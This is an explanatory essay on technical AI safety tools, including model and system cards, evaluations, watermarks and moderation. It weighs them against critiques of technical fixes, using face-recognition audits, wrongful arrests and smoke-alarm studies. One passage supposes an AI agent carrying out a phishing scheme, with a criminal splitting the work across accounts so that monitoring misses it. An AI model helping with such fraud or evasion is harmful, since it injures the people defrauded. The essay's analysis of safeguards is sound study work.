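# Technical safety measures against AI harm: what model cards, system cards, evaluations, watermarks and moderation can and cannot do

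## What the five tools are and what is asked of them

Companies that build artificial intelligence answer most worries about harm with technical tools. Model cards and system cards are documents that describe what a company has built, how it was tested and where it fails. Evaluation suites are batches of tests, which developers usually run before a release. Watermarks and signed file data mark content as machine-made. Content moderation screens what people type in, what the system produces and what people post. The harms these tools are meant to address include face detectors that work badly for darker-skinned women, chatbots that help someone plan an attack, fraud, and sexual images of people who never agreed to them.

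### The model and the deployed system

A *model* is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. People almost always encounter a model as part of a *deployed system*, which also includes its instructions, filters, tools, interface, users and operator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) with guidance from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) repeat a common comparison of the model to an engine, which needs a chassis, wheels and steering before anyone can drive it.

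Suppose two firms build apps on the same rented model. The first is a tutoring app for schools. Its standing instructions limit the model to algebra and to giving hints instead of answers, each session ends with the lesson, and a teacher can read the transcript. The second is a companion app. Its instructions tell the model to play an affectionate friend, its memory runs for months, and the firm earns subscription money only while the user keeps coming back. A fourteen-year-old types "I can't do this any more" into both. In the tutoring app, the message is probably about quadratic equations. In the companion app, at two in the morning, it may be a sign of distress, and no teacher will read it. A test of the model without either app's instructions or features gives one result for both products, so it cannot show how their risks differ.

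### The five tools

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed the *model card*, a record of one or two pages that a team publishes with a model it releases. The team records who built the model and when, which uses it intended and which it rules out, how well the model performs and on what data, and what ethical concerns and caveats remain. An exclusion might be that the model works only on black-and-white images. The intended readers include software developers, organisations choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model's decisions, who might use the card to seek a remedy. The card is meant to stop people from using a model where it is unsuitable and to reveal its errors before they harm anyone. At the time, people often discovered errors only after being affected by them. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media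 Lab, learned that commercial face recognition had a problem when it failed to detect her face.

Mitchell and colleagues therefore asked for *disaggregated evaluation*, which means reporting results separately for each group of people or type of condition, because an average can hide large differences. For example, a detector that misses 5 percent of faces overall may miss 2 percent among five-sixths of the people in the test and 20 percent among the remaining sixth. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and drew their reason from a failed 1976 lawsuit in which Emma DeGraffenreid and others accused General Motors of discriminating against Black women. The judges found no discrimination because the company hired both women and Black people, but the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for the factory were men.

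A *system card* is a long report on the tests, risks and safeguards of a model or system, which the developer publishes with a major release. Sidhpurwala and colleagues credit Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, with formalising the idea, based on the argument that risk arises from how data, model and product interact and not from the model alone. The GPT-5 card from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, covers abilities, limits and safety tests, including tests by the outside evaluators METR and Apollo. Anthropic publishes similar cards for its Claude models. Meta's own 22 system cards instead explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. Names vary between companies. Microsoft's "Transparency Notes" serve much the same purpose, and Google mostly keeps the name "model card". The typical reader is an organisation deciding whether to adopt a system and what checks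 of its own to add, though researchers and regulators also read the cards. A card should tell the adopter about weaknesses the developer knows of, so that it does not rely on the product unaware of them.

An *evaluation suite* is a fixed set of tests run on a model, usually before release, to measure abilities or unwanted behaviour. Some suites use exam questions, programming problems and simulated office work to measure what a model can do. Others measure whether it has knowledge that would help with a cyberattack, or how often it complies with requests it should refuse. Because the questions stay the same, models' scores can be compared. In red-teaming, a related practice, people or automated systems devise attacks to suit a particular system. Developers write many suites, and academics and outside organisations write others. The main users are developers deciding whether to release a model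 and with what protections, though governments also rely on the results. Several large developers have made what Bengio and colleagues call if-then commitments, which tie these decisions to test results. If testing shows that a model could give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon, for instance, the company adds stronger security, access controls and monitoring. The suite is meant to prevent a dangerous model from being released without safeguards because nobody tested it.

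*Watermarks* and *provenance metadata* are both used to show where a piece of content came from. A watermark is a statistical signal hidden in the content itself, which people do not notice but a matching detector can find. In text it is usually a slight bias in the choice of words, in images and video a faint pattern across the pixels, and in audio a pattern in the sound wave. Provenance metadata is signed information attached to the file, much as a phone stores the time and camera settings with a photograph. The main standard for it is C2PA, which was developed by an industry coalition and is presented to the public as Content Credentials. The company that runs the generator normally adds the watermark, while cameras and editing programs can also write metadata. The intended users are platforms that label posts, journalists who check pictures, and researchers who follow the spread of synthetic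 media. Both measures are meant to keep people from mistaking generated material for a genuine recording or for someone's own writing.

*Content moderation* means detecting prohibited inputs, outputs or posts and acting on them. It relies on automatic classifiers (programs that sort items into allowed and forbidden), human reviewers, or both. In a chatbot, one filter may check the user's request before it reaches the model, and another may check the answer before it reaches the user. A separate monitor can scan a user's conversations for signs of misuse so that the operator can close the account. Social networks mostly moderate posts after they are published. Whoever operates the deployed system is responsible for moderation and is also the tool's main user. The operator need not be the company that trained the model. Moderation is supposed to stop a harmful item before it reaches anyone,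 or at least before it reaches many people, and to stop a harmful user from continuing.

### Where the tools sit among other safeguards

Bengio and colleagues group technical safeguards by the stage at which they act. During development, a company can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model on human ratings of its answers, or train it to withstand attacks. Once the system is running, the operator can monitor and control it through measures such as content filters, human approval of important decisions, and "sandboxing", which limits what an AI agent can access. Watermarks and metadata fall under ecosystem monitoring, which covers tools for studying content and models already in circulation.

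The *International AI Safety Report* covers cards and evaluations in a different part, under risk management, where it treats evaluations as a way of analysing risk and cards as a form of documentation. The separation makes sense because a filter can block a message by itself, while a card or a test score has no effect until somebody reads it and acts on it. The report places watermarks among the technical safeguards, but in this respect a watermark is closer to a card, since it changes nothing for a viewer until someone runs the detector and shows the result.

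No single safeguard is perfect, so Bengio and colleagues describe a strategy of "defence-in-depth", in which several independent layers cover one another's gaps, as vaccines, masks and hand-washing do against infection. They caution that these layers mainly address accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks, which arise from the way AI changes human behaviour, organisations and society.

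### Structural harm and the optimisation-mode response

The political philosopher Iris Marion Young gave the best-known account of harm that has no culprit. *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (Young, 2003) describes Sandy, a single mother with a steady job who faces homelessness. A developer is converting her building, the flats near her work cost too much, she has spent her savings on a car for the commute, and landlords want three months' rent as a deposit. Nobody in the story breaks a rule, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Young argues that Sandy's situation isn't bad luck either, because a shortage of decent, cheap housing is predictable in a city that leaves housing to the market. It results from the normal actions of renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners, and usually no one can trace a particular part of the harm to a particular act.

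*Structural harm* here means harm that institutions, incentives and unequal power produce together, without any single faulty part causing it. The term is a little wider than Young's "structural injustice". In his chapter of Browne and McKeown (2024), *What Is Structural Injustice?*, the philosopher Jonathan Wolff points out that some structural harms may not be unjust, such as the smoke when a whole town heats its homes with fallen wood. Wolff also sides with critics who think Young separated structure from blame too sharply, because a powerful company can build a harmful structure on purpose. This criticism is relevant to the AI industry, where a few firms decide so much.

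An *optimisation-mode response* addresses a harm by choosing a measurable stand-in for it and improving that measure, while leaving the surrounding arrangement unchanged. In Sandy's city, it might be new software that halves the time officials need to process a housing-subsidy form, while the number of homes she could afford stays the same. The term is not an established one, but the idea is familiar. Wolff writes of papering over the cracks in a wall when the fault lies in the building, and cites Simone Weil's remark that a man who is thirsty because of a stomach wound needs treatment for the wound, not a drink. Bengio and colleagues report a similar concern within AI research. Some researchers argue that most technical methods for balancing different people's preferences in a model leave social power and concentrated wealth untouched, and may draw attention away from them. An optimisation-mode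 response is not necessarily a mistake. Wolff thinks papering over cracks is sometimes right, at least in the short term, and the wider argument about technical fixes has both defenders and critics.

### Errors, base rates and four questions

Any device that sorts the harmful from the harmless can make two kinds of error. A smoke alarm that goes off over burnt toast has produced a *false positive*, and one that stays silent in a fire has produced a *false negative*. The *false positive rate* is the share of innocent items that a detector wrongly flags. The trouble a given rate causes depends on the *base rate*, which is how common the thing the detector looks for is among everything it checks. Suppose a filter catches every dangerous message and wrongly flags one innocent message in a hundred. If 100 messages in a million are dangerous, it will flag those 100 and about 10,000 innocent ones.

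False alarms can also lead to misses. According to the US National Fire Protection Association's *Home Fire Deaths and Smoke Alarm Fact Sheet*, half of the smoke alarms that were present but did not sound in US home fires between 2005 and 2009 had missing or disconnected batteries. False alarms were the leading reason for disconnection.

Accuracy is therefore only the start of what anyone needs to know about a safety tool. Four questions cover the distance from the test bench to the harm:

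1. Is the tool accurate?
2. Does that hold for the deployed system?
3. Does someone able to act do so?
4. Does the action reduce the harm?

A tool can pass one of these questions and fail the next, as smoke alarms show. *Smoke Alarms for Informal Settlements* (Pharoah, Zweig and colleagues, 2022) describes a project in Cape Town that began with fire tests in full-scale shacks. Photoelectric alarms, which are good at detecting the large particles of a smouldering fire, did best overall, so the answer to the first question was yes. The project then installed 1,200 of them in a settlement of about 1,400 dwellings and followed them for a year. In small rooms with low roofs, the alarms were set off by frying meat, bath steam and cigarettes, and probably by dust and insects. False alarms increased over the months, and many households took the devices down. The setting also matters in ordinary American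 housing. For fires large enough to trigger an alarm, NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* gives a success rate of 94 percent for alarms wired to the mains and 81 percent for those on batteries.

On the third question, the results in Cape Town were better. Alarms went off in eleven real fires that year, and in ten of them a neighbour put out the fire, helped to put it out or rescued the occupant. In five the resident was not at home, so nobody would have heard the alarm if the house had been isolated. But people who hear an alarm do not always act immediately. One woman woke to a neighbour's alarm but went outside only a little later, when she felt the heat, and that fire destroyed four dwellings before residents put it out.

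The Cape Town team could not measure whether alarms reduce injuries across a whole population, because it had no reliable earlier count of fires in the settlement to compare with. DiGuiseppi, Roberts and colleagues (2002) did measure this in a randomised trial in London, *Incidence of fires and related injuries after giving out free smoke alarms*. The trial covered forty electoral wards in two inner boroughs and gave out 20,050 alarms in some of them, with free installation on request. Over the next two years, the rate of fire injuries in the wards that received alarms was 1.3 times the rate in the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Injuries did not fall because the giveaway had not left more homes with working alarms. When the researchers checked a sample of homes, 16 percent had a working alarm in the wards with the giveaway and 17 percent in the wards without it.

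A working fire alarm doesn't remove the cause of a fire, even when a neighbour responds to it. Pharoah and colleagues trace the fires in Cape Town's settlements to paraffin stoves, candles and overloaded sockets in homes made of wood and plastic. They attribute those conditions to poverty and to apartheid-era planning that pushed Black South Africans to the edge of the city. They still recommend alarms, redesigned to suit the dwellings and combined with safer wiring and walls that do not burn.

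## The argument that technical fixes misread structural problems, and the replies

Engineers and their critics have argued for about sixty years over advice like the Cape Town team's, and over whether a device that eases a social problem brings a real solution nearer or delays it. Critics of AI safety tools took much of their argument from this older dispute.

### Weinberg, Morozov and the quick fix

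Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who ran the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory, coined the term "technological fix" in 1965 (Johnston, 2018, *Alvin Weinberg and the Promotion of the Technological Fix*). He argued for such fixes a year later in *Can Technology Replace Social Engineering?* (Weinberg, 1966). He reasoned that social problems exist because many people behave in ways society finds unacceptable, and that changing their minds one by one is slow and uncertain. Solving a technological problem, he thought, takes far fewer decisions. His example was the Manhattan Project, which he considered relatively simple to organise once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue atomic energy.

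Weinberg therefore looked for devices that work without relying on people to change their behaviour. A contraceptive coil requires one decision, whereas the pill requires one every day. A safer car protects drivers even if they are drunk, and a desalination plant supplies Southern California with water without requiring residents to give up their lawns. He even thought the hydrogen bomb was the nearest thing to a fix for war, because it frightened leaders even though it didn't make them better people.

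He admitted that fixes tend to be "incomplete and metastable, to replace one social problem with another", and his best example was the peace kept by nuclear weapons. He accepted that technology would never replace social reform and that some problems needed measures like the Supreme Court's ruling on desegregation. But he thought a fix could make a hard problem easier and give people more time to solve it.

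Weinberg's definition of a social problem is harder to accept because it attributes the problem to how individuals behave. In Young's story of Sandy, a single mother facing homelessness, nobody behaves badly, so there is no bad habit for a technical fix to bypass.

The writer Evgeny Morozov attacked the thinking behind such fixes in his book *To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013). He called it "solutionism", a notion that LSE's *Book Review* (2013) traces to urban planning and the social study of science. In a passage printed by Policy Options, a Canadian magazine, Morozov describes people recasting complex social situations as "neatly defined problems with definite, computable solutions". He complains that people in Silicon Valley who plan to improve politics or cooking have only a perfunctory interest in either. He worries about the stage before anything is built, when people who already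 have a solution in mind decide what the problem is.

Weinberg had noticed the same effect, but he thought it provided a useful focus, whereas Morozov considered it a distortion. Weinberg doubted that Americans would have worried nearly as much about running out of energy if nuclear power had not been available as a neat answer.

### Selbst and colleagues: five traps

In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) brought the criticism to machine-learning research that tries to make algorithms fair. Computer scientists learn early to treat a system as a box with inputs and outputs and to ignore whatever surrounds it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit fails for fairness, because fairness is a property of social systems such as courts and labour markets, not of the software inside them. They describe five traps, and their main example is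 the score that some American judges see when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial.

The *framing trap* is to leave part of the system out of the analysis. Suppose a tool recommends release for 70 of 100 white defendants and 70 of 100 Black defendants, which is equal treatment on paper. If the judge then overrules 10 of the recommendations for white defendants and 25 of those for Black defendants, 60 white people and 45 Black people are released. The tool's guarantee of equal treatment covers only its recommendations, and the judge decides who is released.

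The *formalism trap* is the mistake of supposing that a formula can capture a disputed idea. Journalists at ProPublica accused COMPAS, a widely used risk score, of bias because its errors fell unequally on Black and white defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, answered that the score was equally accurate for both. Both can be right if the groups reoffend at different rates. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A tool catches four-fifths of the reoffenders in each group, and four-fifths of the people it flags in each group do reoffend. In the first group it flags 50 people, 10 of them wrongly, so its false positive rate is 10 of the 50 people who do not reoffend, or 20 percent. In the second it flags 20 people, 4 of them wrongly, so the rate is 4 in 80, or 5 percent. Mathematics cannot settle which kind of equality matters more. Selbst and colleagues add that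 procedure matters in law as well as results, since an employer may lawfully dismiss someone for some reasons but not others, though the person loses the job either way.

Engineers fall into the *portability trap* when they move a tool to a setting with different concerns. A false positive in a hiring filter wastes one interview, while in a court it can keep someone in jail. The *ripple effect trap* is forgetting that a new tool changes how people behave. A judge may defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or may come to care more about the risk of reoffending than about rehabilitation because only the risk has a number. The *solutionism trap* is never considering that the best answer may involve no technology. A team that starts from a model and keeps adding context does not ask whether to build the model at all.

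Selbst and colleagues call most individual papers in their field excellent on their own terms. They ask designers to include at least one human element, such as the judge, in what they analyse.

Later writers use these ideas to support at least four different claims about technical safety measures. The claims rest on different premises, so a fact that refutes one may not affect the others.

### The measure misses the harm

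Developers can only improve what they can measure, so they choose a measurable stand-in for the harm. According to this claim, the stand-in is a poor measure of the harm, either from the start or once people start trying to improve the number.

Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown*, criticises "apolitical optimization", his term for the belief that AI can produce solutions to social problems that stand above politics. He compares three cases. When a factory uses AI to detect the vibrations of a part that is about to fail, hardly anyone disputes the goal or the method. When a school uses AI to help pupils learn, everybody shares the goal, but a system that follows children's behaviour and friendships raises disputes about privacy and about what teachers are for. When a government wants AI to make "better" political decisions, even the goal is not agreed. People must specify a goal before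 AI can optimise for it, so AI cannot decide for them what "better" means. The criticism is limited, since Rehak's comparison gives no reason to distrust the factory's sensors.

An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech research centre at Columbia University, distinguishes a hazard, which is a possible source of harm, from the harm people suffer. After Hurricane Katrina killed nearly 1,400 people, the United States built a $14.5 billion flood-control system around New Orleans. But weakened public services and other crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levees, and stronger levees don't fix those problems. The essay argues that AI governance follows the same pattern, with each company reducing the hazards in its own component and nobody checking whether the combined effort reduces harm.

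This is the easiest of the four claims to test. A researcher can measure the harm separately from the stand-in, before and after the improvement, ideally with a comparison group. If the harm falls as the stand-in improves and nothing else has changed, the claim is wrong about that tool. The claim was right in the London smoke alarm trial, where giving out alarms did not reduce fire injuries.

### The context decides the harm

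Even a perfect measurement of a model may be a poor guide to danger that lies in what people do with the output. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, give the example of phishing, in which a fraudster's email lures someone to a fake login page. The email may say only that a deadline is near and that the recipient should click a link, as ordinary office emails do. The malicious part is the page behind the link, which the model has no access to, so it could refuse every possible phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

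They argue that the same output can be harmless or harmful depending on facts outside it, and that the model has no access to those facts. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, for instance in the scanners and lists of blocked addresses that already stop phishing whoever wrote the message. Since someone can always misuse a model, they think tests before release should give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do.

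Narayanan and Kapoor say their claim mainly concerns misuse and applies less strongly to bias or accidents. It does not cover content that is wrong in any context, such as sexual images of children, which they think developers should train models to refuse to produce. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some interventions make sense on the model and others on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than the papers' titles suggest, and they differ over where to start looking for a remedy.

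The claim would be weaker if a change to a model reduced real misuse across many products without causing many refusals of innocent requests. The premise about missing facts is also weaker than it was in March 2024, when the essay appeared. A chatbot asked for one email has very little information about its purpose, while an AI agent that writes the email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has evidence of malice in its own task. A careful criminal can still hide that evidence by dividing the work among several accounts.

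### Measuring gives cover to those who profit

A third group of critics looks at who gains from technical fixes. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, borrow a distinction from Tim Wu, a legal scholar who studied how file-sharing programs dealt with copyright law. Some technologies help a company avoid existing rules, and others help it change future rules. Encrypted messaging is an example of avoidance. It protects users' privacy and spares the company the cost of answering government demands for messages, because it cannot read them.

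Yew and Judge put safety evaluations among the technologies that shape future rules. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, a Californian safety bill, Anthropic cited the immaturity of evaluation science as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". OpenAI had told the US government a year earlier that it should help such practices mature. This reasoning makes companies the experts on whether their own products are safe and favours voluntary commitments over binding rules. Yew and Judge say that people who judge the technologies only by their advertised purpose will miss this other function, but they do not say that the technologies fail to protect anyone. The Californian example is mixed, because Anthropic told the state's governor the same year that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

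Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, apply Young's ideas to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to rank models. High scores bring prestige, citations and public trust, and as models get more expensive to build, a few rich laboratories collect most of these rewards. Smaller laboratories lose influence over what the field studies, although most of the researchers involved do nothing wrong. Branford and Kraft also describe more questionable conduct by OpenAI, which paid to have FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, created and then advertised its o3 model's score on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the research group that built the test, kept the funding secret until OpenAI announced o3, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train the model on the problems. Branford and Kraft add that many benchmarks do not clearly measure what their names suggest.

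The claim holds only if companies benefit from looking safe and the public or lawmakers mistake the testing for protection. Plenty of evidence supports the first condition, but alone it proves little, because testing can help both the company and the public, just as a hygiene inspection can help both a restaurant and its diners. The useful evidence is whether a company publishes results that hurt it, whether it delays a product because of them, and whether outsiders can run tests it would rather not see. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to do badly on these measures. A developer that built the strongest possible hacking tool from its own model might learn that criminals could do the same and that it couldn't stop them, so it is better off not finding out. A company that repeatedly looked for such results, published them and lost sales as a result would be a strong counterexample.

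### Effort on fixes displaces regulation or refusal

Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum argued in their 2018 essay *The Seductive Diversion of "Solving" Bias in Artificial Intelligence* that bias is real, but treating it as a puzzle for computer scientists hides its social causes. They added that fixing bias can make matters worse, since a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone is more effective for mass surveillance., in their view, the focus on repairing a system also distracts from whether it should exist and who gets to decide. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) described the resulting split between "bias-fixers", who included most large technology companies, and "bias-blockers", who wanted AI kept out of some decisions altogether.

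Hartzog, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *Against AI Half Measures*, extend the argument to lawmaking. They define a half measure as an action not forceful or decisive enough for the risks. Their examples are transparency rules, bias reduction, corporate ethics codes and individual control over data. A law California passed in 2023, for instance, requires an inventory of the high-risk automated systems its agencies use, with a description of any measures against bias. An agency with no such measures can comply by saying so. Hartzog and colleagues fear that such laws leave people unprotected while giving the impression that lawmakers have done enough. They want lawmakers to ban the most dangerous systems, impose legal duties of loyalty and care towards users, and let injured people sue.

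Ruster (2025), in *Responsible AI Practices*, finds a similar mismatch inside companies. Staff trying to make AI more responsible face obstacles such as a lack of power to act and a division of labour in which each team answers only for its own module. Technical toolkits adjust the algorithm but do not remove these obstacles.

Displacement is the hardest of the four claims to establish because it concerns laws that were never passed. It assumes that attention is scarce and that a partial measure uses up the will to pass a fuller one. If so, places that adopt audits and disclosure rules early should be slower to adopt prohibitions, and the claim is wrong if they adopt them sooner. Hartzog and colleagues themselves supply some contrary evidence. They cite bills in Connecticut, California and Colorado that combine transparency with stronger obligations, and they call transparency a "foundational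 and stackable" half measure that lawmakers can build on.

### Face analysis: lower error rates and continuing arrests

Face analysis is a good test of all four claims because researchers measured a flaw, companies fixed much of it, and the technology continued to harm people.

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They collected 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted them by gender and skin tone, and ran them through products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese maker of Face++. All three products misclassified fewer than 1 percent of lighter-skinned men but between about 21 and 35 percent of darker-skinned women, the group on which they did worst. Microsoft's overall error rate of about 6 percent obscured the fact that its product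 misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women.

Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and published the results as *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named.

| Company | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Same group, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% |
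| Megvii (Face++) | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | not tested | 22.5% |

The companies that Buolamwini and Gebru had publicly named improved greatly in just over a year. Amazon and Kairos, which had faced no such publicity, performed about as badly in 2018 as the others had in 2017, and neither made any errors on lighter-skinned men. Two companies are a small comparison group, but the pattern suggests that companies had lacked the motive to fix the problem rather than the technical knowledge.

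*Correcting Bias in A.I.* (Silk, 2022) describes a protest by Uber drivers over identity-checking software that failed to recognise many Black drivers, who then could not work. Software that recognised their faces would have removed most of the harm to them.

Better gender labelling does not guarantee fewer wrongful arrests. The audits tested whether a program could label a face as male or female, while police use a program that compares a photograph of an unknown person with a large database and returns the closest matches. Even an accurate search has a base-rate problem. If a program wrongly matches only one pair of faces in 100,000, a search through a million photographs will still return about ten innocent people, and the culprit may not be in the database.

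In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about thirty hours. A facial recognition search had matched a blurry security image to his old driving-licence photo. Police then showed a photo line-up that included him to a security contractor who had seen the theft only on video, and she picked him out. In 2023 the same department arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had nothing to do with, again after a search and a photo line-up.

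The line-up is not independent evidence, because the witness is likely to repeat the program's mistake. The program chose an innocent person because he resembles the suspect, and the witness sees his photograph among those of people who resemble the suspect less.

By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States after face recognition matches. Most of those arrested were Black. The true number is probably higher, since police often do not tell defendants that they used the technology. In April 2025 New York police arrested Trevis Williams after a face recognition search and a photo identification, although he was about eight inches taller than the man the victim had described. Under the department's existing policy, a match alone was not sufficient grounds for arrest.

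Some newer rules also cover the line-up. Under a June 2024 settlement with Robert Williams, Detroit police may not arrest anyone based on a face recognition result alone, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. They must also train officers in the technology's limits and review cases going back to 2017. A Maryland law that took effect in October 2024 restricts searches to serious crimes and bars arrests based only on a match.

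The number of wrongful arrests depends roughly on three quantities multiplied together:

*wrongful arrests = searches × share of searches that put forward an innocent person × share of those people whom police arrest without independent evidence*

Better face recognition software reduces the rate of false matches. But if police search twice as often because of it, halving that rate leaves the number of wrongful arrests unchanged. Detroit's rule targets the share of false matches that lead to arrest, and a ban on police searches brings the number of searches to zero.

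The history supports some of the four claims better than others. The measure did miss this harm, because labelling gender is a different task from identifying a person. Context was also decisive, since a false match does no harm until a detective relies on it. Evidence of displacement is weak. San Francisco barred its city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, a few months after *Actionable Auditing* appeared. In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, Amazon suspended police use of its product, and Microsoft declined to sell its own to American police until a federal law governed it. The protests after the murder of George Floyd were the immediate cause of the companies' decisions, so the audits do not fully explain them. But the audits had given campaigners figures to use, and they do not seem to have made refusal less likely.

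The record is mixed on whether measurement helped companies deflect criticism. IBM responded to the criticism partly by releasing a more varied collection of about a million face photographs in 2019, for research into making face recognition fairer. It had taken them from the photo-sharing site Flickr without asking the people in them, most of whom did not know their pictures were being used.

### When a technical fix works

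Defenders of technical measures mainly reply that partial protection still protects someone, and few claim that the measures are enough. A seat belt can save a passenger even on a badly designed road. Weinberg made this argument when he wrote of buying time, and Newberry, in *Technological Fix*, lists a 1968 essay in which the sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued for treating the symptoms of social problems with technology. Hartzog and colleagues partly agree, since they call bias reduction indispensable and object only to stopping there.

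Reformers also need measurements. *Gender Shades* revealed a difference between groups that an average would have hidden. The changes Selbst and colleagues want would require more measurement, because a study of a whole court must record what judges do as well as what the software recommends. Narayanan and Kapoor want AI companies to publish regular reports on how people misuse their products.

Neither reply says which fixes will work. Daniel Sarewitz and Richard Nelson proposed a way to tell in *Three rules for technological fixes*, published in *Nature* in 2008. As Hill, in *Three rules for technological fixes*, lists them, the conditions are:

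1. The technology largely embodies the cause-and-effect relationship between the problem and the solution.
2. People can judge its effects by relatively unambiguous or uncontroversial criteria.
3. Research improves a standardised technical core that already exists.

Sarewitz and Nelson compared vaccination with teaching children to read. A vaccine contains almost everything necessary to prevent the disease, so it works reliably even within what they called the "notoriously dysfunctional" American health care system. Because its benefit is hard to dispute, doctors, parents, schools, insurers and manufacturers can coordinate around it. Researchers have also had a working technique to improve for more than two centuries, because people developed the first vaccine through trial and folk wisdom long before anyone could explain it.

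Reading instruction has no equivalent technological fix. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* reports the experts' view that no teaching method has remained dominant and that there is no compelling evidence of improvement after a century of effort. Research on reading reaches pupils only through teachers, training, incentives and school organisation, and each of these can weaken its effect.

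The conditions are only a guide. Sarewitz and Nelson used them to argue that climate research should favour machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air over low-carbon energy. That advice now looks poor, because solar power has since become cheap and common while the machines still remove very little. But the conditions do fit the history of face analysis. Gender-labelling errors met all three, because the fault lay in the software, anyone could count the mistakes, and engineers had a working product to retrain. The same was largely true of the identity check that locked out Uber drivers. Wrongful arrest fails the first condition, because a detective, a witness and a judge all play a part before anyone goes to jail, and better software would still leave those decisions to them.

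## Model cards on Hugging Face: what developers disclose and whether it matters

A model card also depends on other people's decisions, starting with what the developer chooses to write in it. Most of the evidence on how people write and use cards comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models for download.

### What a reader can learn from a complete card

Mitchell and colleagues proposed nine sections for a model card and filled them in for a small model that judges whether a face in a photograph is smiling. Under *model details*, they name researchers at Google and the University of Toronto as the developers and give the date (2018) and version number, so a reader can look for a newer release. They also explain that they trained the network to recognise faces, then retrained it on smiles.

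The example card for a smile-detection model in "Model Cards for Model Reporting" lists its intended uses as adding cartoon smiles to pictures, describing photographs to blind people and finding smiling photos. It rules out detecting emotions, because the people who labelled the photographs judged physical appearance rather than feelings. A firm that wants to score how happy its shop assistants are can therefore see that the model is unsuitable.

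*Factors* are conditions that may change how well a model works. The team lists gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity, but says it tested only gender and age, the ones labelled in its data. The untested factors are probably the most useful information on the card. *Gender Shades* had just shown how badly face software could perform on darker skin, and a company planning to sell a camera in Nigeria can see from the card that the team did not check this model for the same fault.

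Under *metrics*, the team defines four error rates, two of which are easy to confuse. The false negative rate is the share of real smiles that the model misses, while the false discovery rate is the share of its "smiling" labels that are wrong. The maker of an app that picks out cheerful photos would care more about false discoveries, because users see the wrong picks and rarely notice a missing one. The rates apply when the model labels faces with scores above 0.5 as smiling. A higher cut-off would usually give fewer false smiles and more missed ones.

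The *training data* and *evaluation data* both come from CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs, so the model will probably make more errors on blurry family snapshots than the card suggests. The *quantitative analyses* give the error rates for men and women, for younger and older people, and for combinations of the two. The model wrongly labels older men as smiling much more often than it does other groups, and it misses men's smiles more often than women's. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the model may not suit a diverse audience.

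The *ethical considerations* are very short, even though the inventors of the format wrote them. The team notes that the faces belong to public figures and that it inferred nothing new about them. The section does not mention, for example, an employer using the model to watch staff. The *caveats and recommendations* repeat that race and skin type are untested and describe the better-labelled photographs that a proper test would need.

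Mitchell and colleagues' second example is a model that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. Its first version did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth did much better. A card for version 1 would mislead someone using version 5, so they want developers to update the card with every release.

### What developers fill in

Few cards on Hugging Face are as complete as the smile detector's. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the site as of October 2022, when it held 74,970 models. Only 32,111 (43 percent) had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained.

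| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers most often described how they had trained a model. Few cards had a section on environmental impact, and model-building software had inserted most of those automatically. Only 8 percent of the sections on uses mentioned misuse or unsuitable uses. Test results usually covered everyone together, although disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for different groups, was a central aim of the original proposal.

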